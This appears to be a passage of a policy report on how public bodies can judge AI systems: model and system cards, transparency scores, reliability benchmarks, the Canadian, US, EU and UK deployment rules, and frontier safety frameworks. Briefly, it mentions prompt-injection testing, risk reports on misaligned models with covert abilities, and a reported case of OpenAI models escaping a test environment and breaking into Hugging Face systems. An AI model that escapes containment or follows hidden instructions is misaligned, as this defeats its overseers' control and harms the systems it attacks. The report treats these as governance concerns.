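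*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each model with a one- or two-page record. The expected readers included organisations deciding whether to adopt the model. The table lists the nine sections the paper suggested, with entries from its example, a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What it covers | Smile detector |
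|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version and type | Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Uses the developer had in mind, and uses it advises against | Adding cartoon smiles or finding smiling photos, but not judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | Age and gender tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting may also matter |
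| Metrics | The measures of performance, and any threshold | Four error rates, at a threshold of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | The data used for testing | Photos of celebrities from a public dataset |
| Training data | The data used for training | Other photos from the same dataset |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Error rates by gender, by age, and by both together |
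| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and precautions | The people in the photos are public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and further tests | No results by race or skin type |

Overall, each of the four error rates was between 4% and 14%, but the rates varied more between groups. When the program decided that an older man was smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed men's smiles more often than women's.

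The first of those findings concerns the false discovery rate, the share of positive results that are wrong. Like the share of police alerts that were false, it depends on the base rate, so it could be higher for older men simply because fewer of them were smiling in the photographs. A reader therefore also needs the false positive rate, which the card gives. A deployer can estimate precision from its own base rate and the developer's false positive and false negative rates, provided its cases resemble the ones the developer tested.

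Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups. Their example is a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976 over its treatment of Black women. The judges concluded that the company could not be discriminating because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories, but the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

The second example in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is a program that rates how toxic a comment is. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated them much more evenly. A deployer that read the card for the wrong version would have misjudged the program's bias.

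Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's reliability depends on the people who write it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading reports of a model's results, and they recommended using cards alongside outside audits.

### What the system cards of 2026 contain

Unlike the smile detector, which does one job, a general-purpose language model can do thousands, and no developer could publish an error rate for each. The companies that build the most powerful models now publish system cards, which are much longer than model cards and concentrate on general abilities and safety. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July, lists sections up to page 193. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

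Much of both cards concerns whether the models could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. Other parts are closer to a public body's concerns, such as the Opus 5 card's tests of professional office work, legal tasks, health questions and several languages. That card's bias tests cover political even-handedness and elections, and include a benchmark that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a short text does not contain the answer. Neither model comes with a short list of intended uses like the smile detector's. Anthropic has a separate usage policy that prohibits some uses and sets requirements for high-risk ones.

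Anthropic found that Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made slightly more false factual claims. This can happen if a model attempts more questions instead of declining them. Out of 100 questions, an older model might get 60 right and 10 wrong and decline the other 30, while a newer one gets 70 right and 12 wrong and declines 18. A deployer worried mainly about invented facts in case files might prefer the older model. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 stated an answer confidently although it was unsure. Officials who check only the answers that sound unsure would miss these cases.

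Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5's bias results are broadly comparable to those for Opus 5, and that it is slightly more even-handed on political topics. For a deployer already satisfied with Opus 5, this suggests that upgrading will not make bias much worse, but it does not help a new customer decide whether Opus 5 was good enough. A benchmark about stereotypes also does not measure whether a model leaves more out of a summary when the applicant writes in poor English.

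Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 tests itself, though outsiders contributed some. For Opus 5.5, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) had ten working days of access to the model to test whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. That question is important, but a benefits office doesn't need it answered. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

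Suppose a council wants to use Opus 5.5 to summarise housing applications. The council could learn from the system card that the model is very capable, how it compares with earlier models, and which kinds of mistake to look for. It still would not know how often the model invents or omits a fact in these summaries, whether that happens more with some applicants than others, or how many of the errors its staff would catch.

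The council would also probably buy a finished product from a software company, which adds its own instructions and may connect the model to a database of documents. The developer's card describes the model before these additions. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation, points out that tools built on the same model can differ in how well they suit legal work.

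### How much developers disclose

A document also has to contain enough detail for a reader to judge the tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model and how they built it. The average score was 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36.

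The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the researchers had since changed the indicators and added several companies, so the drop in the average probably exaggerates the decline in transparency. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, also mentions the change in criteria, but it reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Some of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

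For a deployer, the most important findings concern testing. According to Wan and colleagues, developers usually publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model trained on the answers can do well on a benchmark and badly on a new file. A department's unpublished case files are unlikely to be in the training data, which is a good reason to test on them.

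The index measures openness, and a company can be completely open about a poor model. Customers may have some influence over disclosure, since the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. If those companies disclose more because their customers demand it, a government department could probably also get more information by asking before it signs a contract.

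### Why a score of 97% may not mean a reliable model

Benchmarks usually give a model credit for answering each question correctly once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could keep getting the same easy questions right. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, in sets of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

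The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so they were able to do the tasks but did not do them consistently.

These figures probably overstate how often good models fail at ordinary easy work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five older models had got wrong and where a wrong answer would look absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the mistakes, so a department that summarises typed text may see fewer mistakes than one that processes photographs or scanned forms.

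The basic problem applies to any task that needs several correct outputs. Suppose an official's decision depends on summaries of an application, a medical report, a tenancy agreement and a landlord's letter. If each summary has a 97% chance of being right and the mistakes are independent, all four will be right in only 89% of cases.

Inconsistency also makes errors harder to find in testing. If a model gets a particular file wrong one time in four, a deployer that runs the file once has a 25% chance of seeing the error. Running it four times raises the chance to 68%. A deployer should run at least some of its test files repeatedly and count how many come out right every time.

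### What public bodies publish about their own tools

British public bodies have a form for describing the tools they use, called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In 2024 the government required central departments to use it and said it planned to extend the requirement to the rest of the public sector. A published record can still leave out the most useful information, as the Department for Work and Pensions' record of its fraud model does.

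Many tools do not appear in the records. Sargeant notes that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, has identified far more public-sector algorithms than the records list. Her own review, published in July 2026, found 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system, including transcription and scheduling software for courts, the Home Office's asylum tools and chatbots that give legal information.

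Only seven of the 45 tools had a published evaluation. One of the other 38 was being evaluated, with results due in 2027. Most of the tools were past the trial stage, and 22 of the 27 in regular use had no public evaluation. Of the seven published evaluations, the government ran three on its own tools, academics ran three, and a vendor commissioned one.

The public often cannot consult the developer's documents, because a claimant who doesn't know which model a tool uses can't look up its system card. Sargeant could not find out which model 26 of the tools used, and another six used an unnamed proprietary model.

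Sargeant notes that internal evaluations may exist, so her figures do not show that 38 organisations failed to investigate. In judicial review, a court would consider any tests the authority had done, published or not. But claimants may have to decide whether to sue before they see that evidence, as the Law Society had to over legal aid fees.

The developers of Caddy, a tool that drafts answers for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, tested it well but reported the results poorly. They ran a randomised trial in which some requests went to Caddy and others went to a supervisor as before. According to Sargeant, they have published only selected results, in a blog post that omits the sample size, the method and any information about the people who asked for help. Caddy already operates in six offices, and a national expansion is planned. Another organisation that wanted to use it could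 learn very little from the trial.

### When a deployer can rely on a developer's document

*Tameside* does not require an authority to do its own tests if relying on someone else's is rational. The equality duty is stricter, but even in *Bridges* the Court of Appeal treated independent verification as an alternative to the police checking for themselves. A public body could therefore rely on a good independent test that someone else had commissioned, if it covered the same software and a similar use. A developer's own figures would be weaker evidence, though still better than the general description of training data that South Wales Police relied on.

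Developers' documents are useful partly because a large developer can test far more than a council can. A council that checks 300 summaries has a 95% chance of finding at least one invented fact if one summary in 100 contains one, but only a 3% chance of finding a serious failure that occurs once in 10,000 summaries. Some tests also require skills that few councils have. For example, Anthropic tests whether its models obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, a trick that an applicant could use to get a more favourable summary. It would also be wasteful for 50 councils to repeat the same general tests on the same model.

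But the developer has a commercial interest in the results, and it doesn't have the council's files, applicants or staff. Even an honest developer cannot measure a fraud model's precision on claims it has never seen. A deployer can also easily apply a good test to the wrong system, as Essex Police did when it used a threshold from another company's software.

| What the deployer needs to know | What a good developer's document can provide | What the deployer has to find out |
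|---|---|---|
| Is the model suitable for this kind of work? | Intended and prohibited uses, general abilities, known weaknesses | Whether its own use fits, including any changes a supplier has made |
| How often will the output be wrong? | Error rates on the developer's test data | Error rates on its own cases |
| What share of flags will be right? | False positive and false negative rates | Whether those rates hold locally, and the local base rate |
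| Are some groups worse off? | Results by group, which show where to look first | Error rates for the people it serves |
| Will staff notice the errors? | Usually nothing | How many its own staff catch |
| Will an update change the results? | The new version's test results | The results of repeating its own tests |

A developer's documents can give a deployer most of the information it needs when the stakes are low and mistakes are easy to see. A council that lets staff use a model to reword internal emails could reasonably read the system card, check the usage policy and try a few examples. If the council used the model to summarise homelessness applications, it would need to measure the errors itself or find a test on very similar files. It would probably make better use of its limited time by rejecting unsuitable models on the basis of published results, then testing one or two on its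 own cases.

Reading the document can also give a deployer more to investigate. The Opus 5 card warns that output quality varies by language, so a department that uses the model on letters in Somali or Pashto has a specific reason to test it in those languages. If the department does not, it will be in a worse position than South Wales Police, who could argue that nobody had given them a reason to suspect their software.

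## Written rules on testing before use, 2019 to 2026

Under *Tameside*, a public body decides how much to investigate, as long as its choice is rational. This gives a manager little help in working out whether an expert must review a fraud model before staff use it, or who must approve it. Since 2019, Canada, the United States and the European Union have written down steps that a deployer must take. Britain relies mostly on guidance, plus some data protection rights for people who face fully automated decisions.

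None of these rules sets a maximum error rate. They differ most in which systems they cover and in what happens to a deployer that ignores them.

### How Canada scores a system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the oldest of these rules, launched in March 2019, and new systems had to comply from April 2020 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). The government has amended it three times, most recently on 24 June 2025. Departments had a year from that date to make older systems comply with the amended version (Etemad 2026, *SCITUS*).

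The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers software that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes software that only advises an officer. Among the guide's examples are estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent and summarising a client's information for an officer who decides eligibility. The directive also covers pilots if their outputs contribute to decisions about real people. If software did write Kémy Adé's job duties, as her lawyer believes, the directive would have applied to it.

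The directive also covers simple rule-based software, but only if it replaces or assists human judgment. Software that just automates a calculation is exempt. The directive would probably have covered Robodebt's income averaging, because the result was used in place of a finding about what someone had earned in each fortnight. But a department could have described the averaging as an exempt calculation, since it was only a division by 26.

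A department must complete an impact assessment when it starts designing a system and again before launch, when it publishes the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. The score, as a percentage of the 169 points, puts the system in one of four levels. The last three columns of the table come from the 2023 text of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

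| Level | Score | Likely effect on people | Expert review before launch | Final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person decides | The department's deputy head |
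| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | At least two experts | A person decides | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

A score of at least 80% on the mitigation questions reduces a department's risk score by 15%. For example, a system that scores 90 points for risk, or 53% of the maximum, is in Level III. If the department also scores 60 points for mitigation, enough for the reduction, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. Under the 2023 text, a Level II system could refuse people without an official making the final decision.

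Under an odder rule in the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This makes sense for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a department that knows less about its system gets a lower risk rating. In *Bridges*, by contrast, the Court of Appeal held that a public body lacking relevant information has to obtain it.

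### What Canadian departments have to test

Some requirements apply at every level. Before launch, the department has to set up processes to test the data and the model for unintended bias, check that the data is accurate and up to date, and consult its lawyers. After launch, it has to monitor outcomes on a schedule and update the impact assessment if the system's function or scope changes. Routine retraining generally does not count as a significant change, but upgrading a system's analytical abilities does, so switching to a more capable language model probably would too.

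If the software is proprietary, the government must keep the right to test it for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and to let outsiders do so. South Wales Police had no such arrangement when NEC refused to release its training data.

The 2023 text required departments to test their models for bias, but that provision did not mention accuracy, so a system that was equally inaccurate for every group could have passed. In November 2024 the government circulated a draft of the next amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which added accuracy and human rights to the tests. The draft also required departments to record complaints and staff overrides of the system, and to use those records to correct problems. The government's summary of the final 2025 amendments mentions stronger testing and monitoring.

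The directive doesn't set a standard for how good a test result must be. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the directive recalled that departments wanted to know what standard they had to meet, and that nobody had developed one. A department that found its model wrongly flagged one group twice as often as another would get no guidance from the directive on whether to launch it.

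A department that can't meet a requirement must ask the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board for an exception. If it breaches the directive, the Treasury Board can impose any measures it considers appropriate under the Financial Administration Act. People affected by a decision don't get compensation under the directive, but the department must tell them how to challenge it.

### The American memoranda

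In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, sets the rules. Its memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024 under President Biden, required agencies to test and assess any AI that affected people's rights or safety by December 2024. The Trump administration replaced it on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, which directs agencies to adopt AI faster but keeps many of the same safeguards.

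M-25-21 applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. This is narrower than the Canadian test. If an officer reads an AI summary alongside the original file, Canada's directive covers the summary because it supports the decision. An American agency could argue that the file was the principal basis. The memorandum presumes that certain listed uses are high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular system does not meet the definition.

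For high-impact AI, the agency has to:

1. test the system before deployment in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use, and plan how to reduce the risks
2. complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and benefits, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and its costs
3. have someone in the agency who did not develop the system review that assessment
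4. train the people who will use it, and make sure they can intervene
5. monitor its performance and any harm after launch
6. give people a way to appeal to a human, and ask users and the public for feedback.

An agency that can't see inside a supplier's model still has to test it. It can send the model queries and study the answers, or give the supplier test data and ask for the results. The first method gives better evidence, because in the second the supplier tests its own product.

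The biggest loss in the change from M-24-10 to M-25-21 is bias testing. M-24-10 required agencies to check whether a system that affected people's rights performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and to reduce any disparity that led to discrimination. M-25-21 has no equivalent requirement. An agency could probably satisfy M-25-21 with a general discussion of civil rights, without calculating error rates by group, and might then miss a gap as large as the one in the invented fraud example.

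Agencies had 365 days to comply, until 3 April 2026. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency has to report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary. Small pilots can also be exempt, unlike in Canada. An agency that doesn't meet the requirements is supposed to stop using the system, but the memorandum sets no fine and gives the public no right to sue. A person harmed by a badly tested system would have to rely on other law, such as the duty in *State Farm* to examine the relevant data.

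### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies as well as public bodies. Its main duties for deployers concern "high-risk" systems, most of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes systems that decide eligibility for public benefits, select job applicants, or help officials examine asylum and visa applications. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules, for example if it does only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people.

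The developer, which the Act calls the provider, has to do most of the testing before it sells a high-risk system. Article 26 then tells the deployer to:

- use the system according to the developer's instructions
- appoint people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and if it appears to present a serious risk, stop using it and notify the developer and the authorities
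- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

These steps don't include measuring errors on the deployer's own cases before launch. The duty about input data comes closest. A benefits office checking whether its data is representative might discover that its claims differ greatly from the ones the developer tested, but it could also comply without running the system on any past claims.

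Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. This applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to those people, who will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. It must then notify a national regulator. In similar cases the deployer can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the developer, so it could describe the risks almost entirely from the developer's documents.

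As Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a deployer takes on the developer's obligations if it uses someone else's system for a new, high-risk purpose. For example, a city council that bought a general chatbot for drafting emails and then used it to assess benefit claims would have to do the testing that the Act expects of a developer.

Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the digital omnibus came into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law moved the date for most Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products to 2028. As of December 2026, no deployer has to follow Article 26 or Article 27 yet. The original Act also gave public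 authorities until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems they were already using into compliance.

One change in the omnibus could improve bias testing. According to Orrick, it widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect some kinds of bias. A deployer can't compare error rates between ethnic groups unless it knows people's ethnicity, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. Critics found the other changes thin. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave more time to comply.

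The Act gives deployers no general way to obtain a waiver, but for exceptional reasons such as public security, a national authority can allow the use of a system that has not yet passed its formal checks. A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a public authority could face no fine for a breach that would cost a private company millions.

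### British guidance and Article 22C

The UK government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles for public bodies, including lawful use, meaningful human control and having the right skills. It advises them to test a product fully before deployment and to keep checking it once it is live. It covers everything from chatbots to fraud models, but it has no compulsory form, minimum test or penalty, and a body doesn't need a waiver to ignore it. A claimant could still cite the Playbook in judicial review as evidence of what a reasonable authority would have done.

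Article 22C of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, is binding but much narrower. It came into force on 5 February 2026 as part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The old law limited significant decisions based solely on automated processing to a few circumstances. The new one allows them more widely but keeps tight limits on the use of sensitive data such as health records. The EU still prohibits such decisions by default, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out.

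In return for that freedom, Article 22C requires the deployer to tell people about the decision, let them comment on it, give them access to human intervention, and let them contest the result. These safeguards can correct a mistake in one person's case, but they don't require the deployer to measure its system's error rates. (A deployer may separately have to do a data protection impact assessment before it starts.)

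Article 22C also leaves out most of the systems that public bodies use. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local government technology office with the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that the UK GDPR rules cover only a subset of automated decision-making. The article doesn't apply if an official is meaningfully involved in a decision. Chambers, a legal publisher, says the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The law firm Stevens & Bolton says rubber-stamping a recommendation isn't enough.

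This gives a deployer another reason to test its reviewers. Suppose a department argues that Article 22C doesn't apply because officials check every refusal that its software recommends. If officials correct 60% of the wrong recommendations in a test with planted errors, the department has good evidence that their involvement is meaningful. If they correct 2%, it may be making automated decisions without the safeguards the law requires. The data protection regulator can investigate and impose fines. In May 2026 it was still consulting on new guidance and published a draft assessment of the guidance's costs and benefits (ICO, 2026).

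Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Lilian Edwards (2025) argue in *The Inscrutable Code?* that Britain's Parliament and courts don't scrutinise government systems enough, before or after deployment, and propose making impact assessments mandatory. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) also proposes regular audits and compulsory incident reports. He cites a count of more than 1,500 public-sector AI contracts, worth a reported £3.35 billion.

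### What inventories and published assessments show

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The 2025 inventory, which OMB updated on 13 April 2026, has 3,611 uses, and agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). M-25-21's testing requirements therefore apply to about one use in eight. That may be reasonable, since many of the others could be tools for routine office work. But agencies classify their own systems, and classing one as high-impact means more work for them.

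The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 15 of 20 agencies had submitted incomplete or inaccurate entries for these inventories. Even a perfect inventory would show only which systems exist and how agencies classify them. To judge the quality of the tests, an auditor would have to examine the samples and results, and preferably repeat some of the tests.

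Canadian departments were slow to submit impact assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an early article on the directive, reported that the only one submitted so far came from the Treasury Board, which wrote the rules. Later assessments include one for a machine-learning tool for managing employment insurance work. It scored 30 points, which put it in Level I, so the department did not need an expert review (Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*). Another is for an AI tool at Public Services and Procurement Canada, the federal purchasing department. Its risk score of 54 fell to 46 after the deduction for mitigation, which put it in Level II.

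A Level II system needs one expert reviewer, who can come from another government institution or from a contractor. This reviewer is more independent than the team that built the system, but hasn't necessarily tested anything. The government's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed peer review and the timing of published assessments among the directive's challenges.

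In November 2025 Canada also published a register of federal AI systems. The government compiled it from existing sources, including impact assessments, answers to MPs and access-to-information requests, which suggests that no complete list existed. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The register classifies systems by their primary users, so a tool that summarises applications for officers may count as internal even though it affects applicants.

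Das and colleagues also found that the register describes what the systems can do but includes little about staff discretion, training or uncertainty. It seldom shows how often officers overrule a system, or how often they should. The researchers studied the register and not the systems, so their findings don't show how well departments test. Not every system in the register needs an impact assessment, because many may play no part in decisions about individuals.

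There is even less evidence for Britain, which has no central record of whether departments follow the Playbook. The best indication is Sargeant's finding that few AI tools in and around the justice system have a published evaluation.

### Whether impact assessments become paperwork

Officials can fill in a form without learning anything about their system. Das and colleagues warn that registers could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". When the Canadian tool was new, Research Money reported Fenwick McKelvey's criticisms that a questionnaire may be a weak way to evaluate a system and that the impact score leaves room for interpretation. The people who answer the questions usually want the project to go ahead, and a lower score means less scrutiny.

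Paperwork can also take a lot of time. Caputo describes how American agencies write defensively because they expect lawsuits. One revision of an air pollution standard, which changed a single number, took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation. If AI rules developed the same way, departments might give up useful systems or spend their whole testing budget on documents.

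Earlier cases support the objection. South Wales Police had an equality impact assessment and Canada's prison service had begun a review of its risk tests, but neither had found out whether its tools were biased.

Some evidence suggests that the forms can change how people think. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), 38 university students took on roles such as product manager and completed one of three existing forms, including Canada's, for an imaginary AI system. The exercise changed some students' views of the system's risks and of who was responsible for them. Students also found problems with the forms' format and content. But they had no project to defend, so the study can't show that officials would run better tests.

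A written assessment lets outsiders see what a deployer failed to do. Bridges, for example, could point to what the police force's assessment left out. Without the document, he would have had to find out what the force had considered before he could challenge it. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards would go further and use audits to strengthen the duty of candour, which requires a public body to disclose the relevant facts to the court in judicial review. Judges would then see evidence about the system itself as well as the public body's description of it.

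Caputo proposes rewarding good tests instead of long documents. American courts would check whether an agency had audited its system to set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and would defer to agencies that had. One audit can support many decisions. If staff spend 20 minutes checking each of 1,000 old files, the test takes about 333 hours, or 12 seconds for each of 100,000 later decisions.

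The objection is therefore strongest against forms that officials can complete without testing anything. Officials would find it much harder to fake answers to a form that asked for the number of cases tested, the error rate for each group, the share of errors that staff caught, and the name of the person who ran the test. None of the rules described here requires a deployer to publish all of those figures.

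### The rules compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. The Canadian column combines the 2023 text with the later guidance.

| | Canada's directive | US M-25-21 | EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 27 | UK AI Playbook | UK GDPR, Article 22C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | About 97 federal institutions | Federal agencies, except for national security systems | Public and private deployers; Article 27 covers mainly public bodies and services | Nobody is legally bound; it advises public bodies | Public and private organisations |
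| What triggers it | Software makes or supports a decision about a person's rights or interests | AI output is a principal basis for a significant decision | The system is high-risk, usually because of its listed use | Any use of AI | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement |
| Before use | Impact assessment, bias testing, legal advice; expert review from Level II | Realistic testing, impact assessment, internal independent review | Trained overseers, suitable input data; rights assessment under Article 27 | Full testing, as advice | Safeguards for the people affected; no testing |
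| After launch | Scheduled monitoring and updated assessments | Monitoring, human appeals, feedback | Monitoring, logs, reports of serious risks | Regular checks, as advice | Human intervention and a right to contest |
| Who can waive it | Enterprise Architecture Review Board | The agency's chief AI officer | No general waiver for deployers | No waiver needed | No general waiver |
| What happens on breach | Measures chosen by the Treasury Board | The agency should stop using the system | Fines, but states decide how far they apply to public authorities | No penalty | Enforcement action and fines |
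| Status | In force; older systems had until June 2026 | In force; compliance date was 3 April 2026 | Applies to most listed uses from 2 December 2027 | Current guidance | In force since 5 February 2026 |

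## Frontier developers' own release standards, 2023 to 2026

Canada's directive, the American memorandum and Article 26 of the EU's AI Act apply to organisations that use AI. The companies that build the most powerful models also have rules, mostly their own, about when a model is safe enough to release. A frontier safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

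The tests under these frameworks are more thorough than anything most public bodies could run, but whether a department can rely on them when choosing a model depends on what the tests are for.

### How a frontier safety framework works

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026, follows the usual sequence:

1. **Name the danger.** OpenAI covers four kinds: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control over a model. It looks for risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident.
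2. **Set a threshold.** For weapons there are three tiers. A model reaches the second if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and the third if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.
3. **Test the model.** OpenAI decides beforehand what scores would suggest that a model has reached a new tier. It also considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model.
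4. **Apply safeguards.** These can include software that blocks dangerous requests, and monitoring of how people use the model after release.
5. **Decide on release.** If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI does not release the model until it has added enough safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them.

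Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and runs early-warning tests that should flag a model before it reaches one. Anthropic sets out its reasoning in long reports. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the argument about misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer did not intend) into eight numbered claims, which critics can challenge one at a time. One claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.

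Testers under these frameworks try to find the most a model can do, because a less thorough test would make a dangerous model look safe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this practice among the features that companies' frameworks share. OpenAI treats even a thorough test as a minimum estimate, since users may later find ways to get better results from the model. A benefits department instead needs to know how reliably a model performs, because a model that summarises a file correctly in only one attempt out of four is useless to it, even though the same success rate at designing a pathogen would make a model dangerous.

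OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence that it had, because OpenAI could not rule it out. The Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *Bridges*, where the police could not rely on the absence of evidence of bias. But OpenAI applies this caution only to the dangers its framework covers.

### Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026

Anthropic released one model under two names on 9 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is the general version. Claude Mythos 5.2, which organisations apply to use, has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and disputes parts of the system card.

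One threshold, CB-2, concerns help with new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. To see how close the model was to it, Anthropic had people use the model on two research problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Each problem had 16 participants, and 13 on the first and 14 on the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Since 16 hours is two working days, the model seems to have made people about seven times as fast.

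The work was not very good, though, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that this kind of test would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. He disagrees with Anthropic about a different threshold, for models that speed up AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up this research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

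A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach "Critical", the highest level for cyberattacks in the Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for its release.

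A department can learn from this that Anthropic seriously examined the model for some extreme risks. The model's tendency to cite weakly relevant papers is also a useful warning that it might cite case law or guidance in a similar way, but the biology test does not show how often it would do so.

### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI tightened its rules after its models escaped from their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company considered its safety rules outdated, was preparing a new version and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind.

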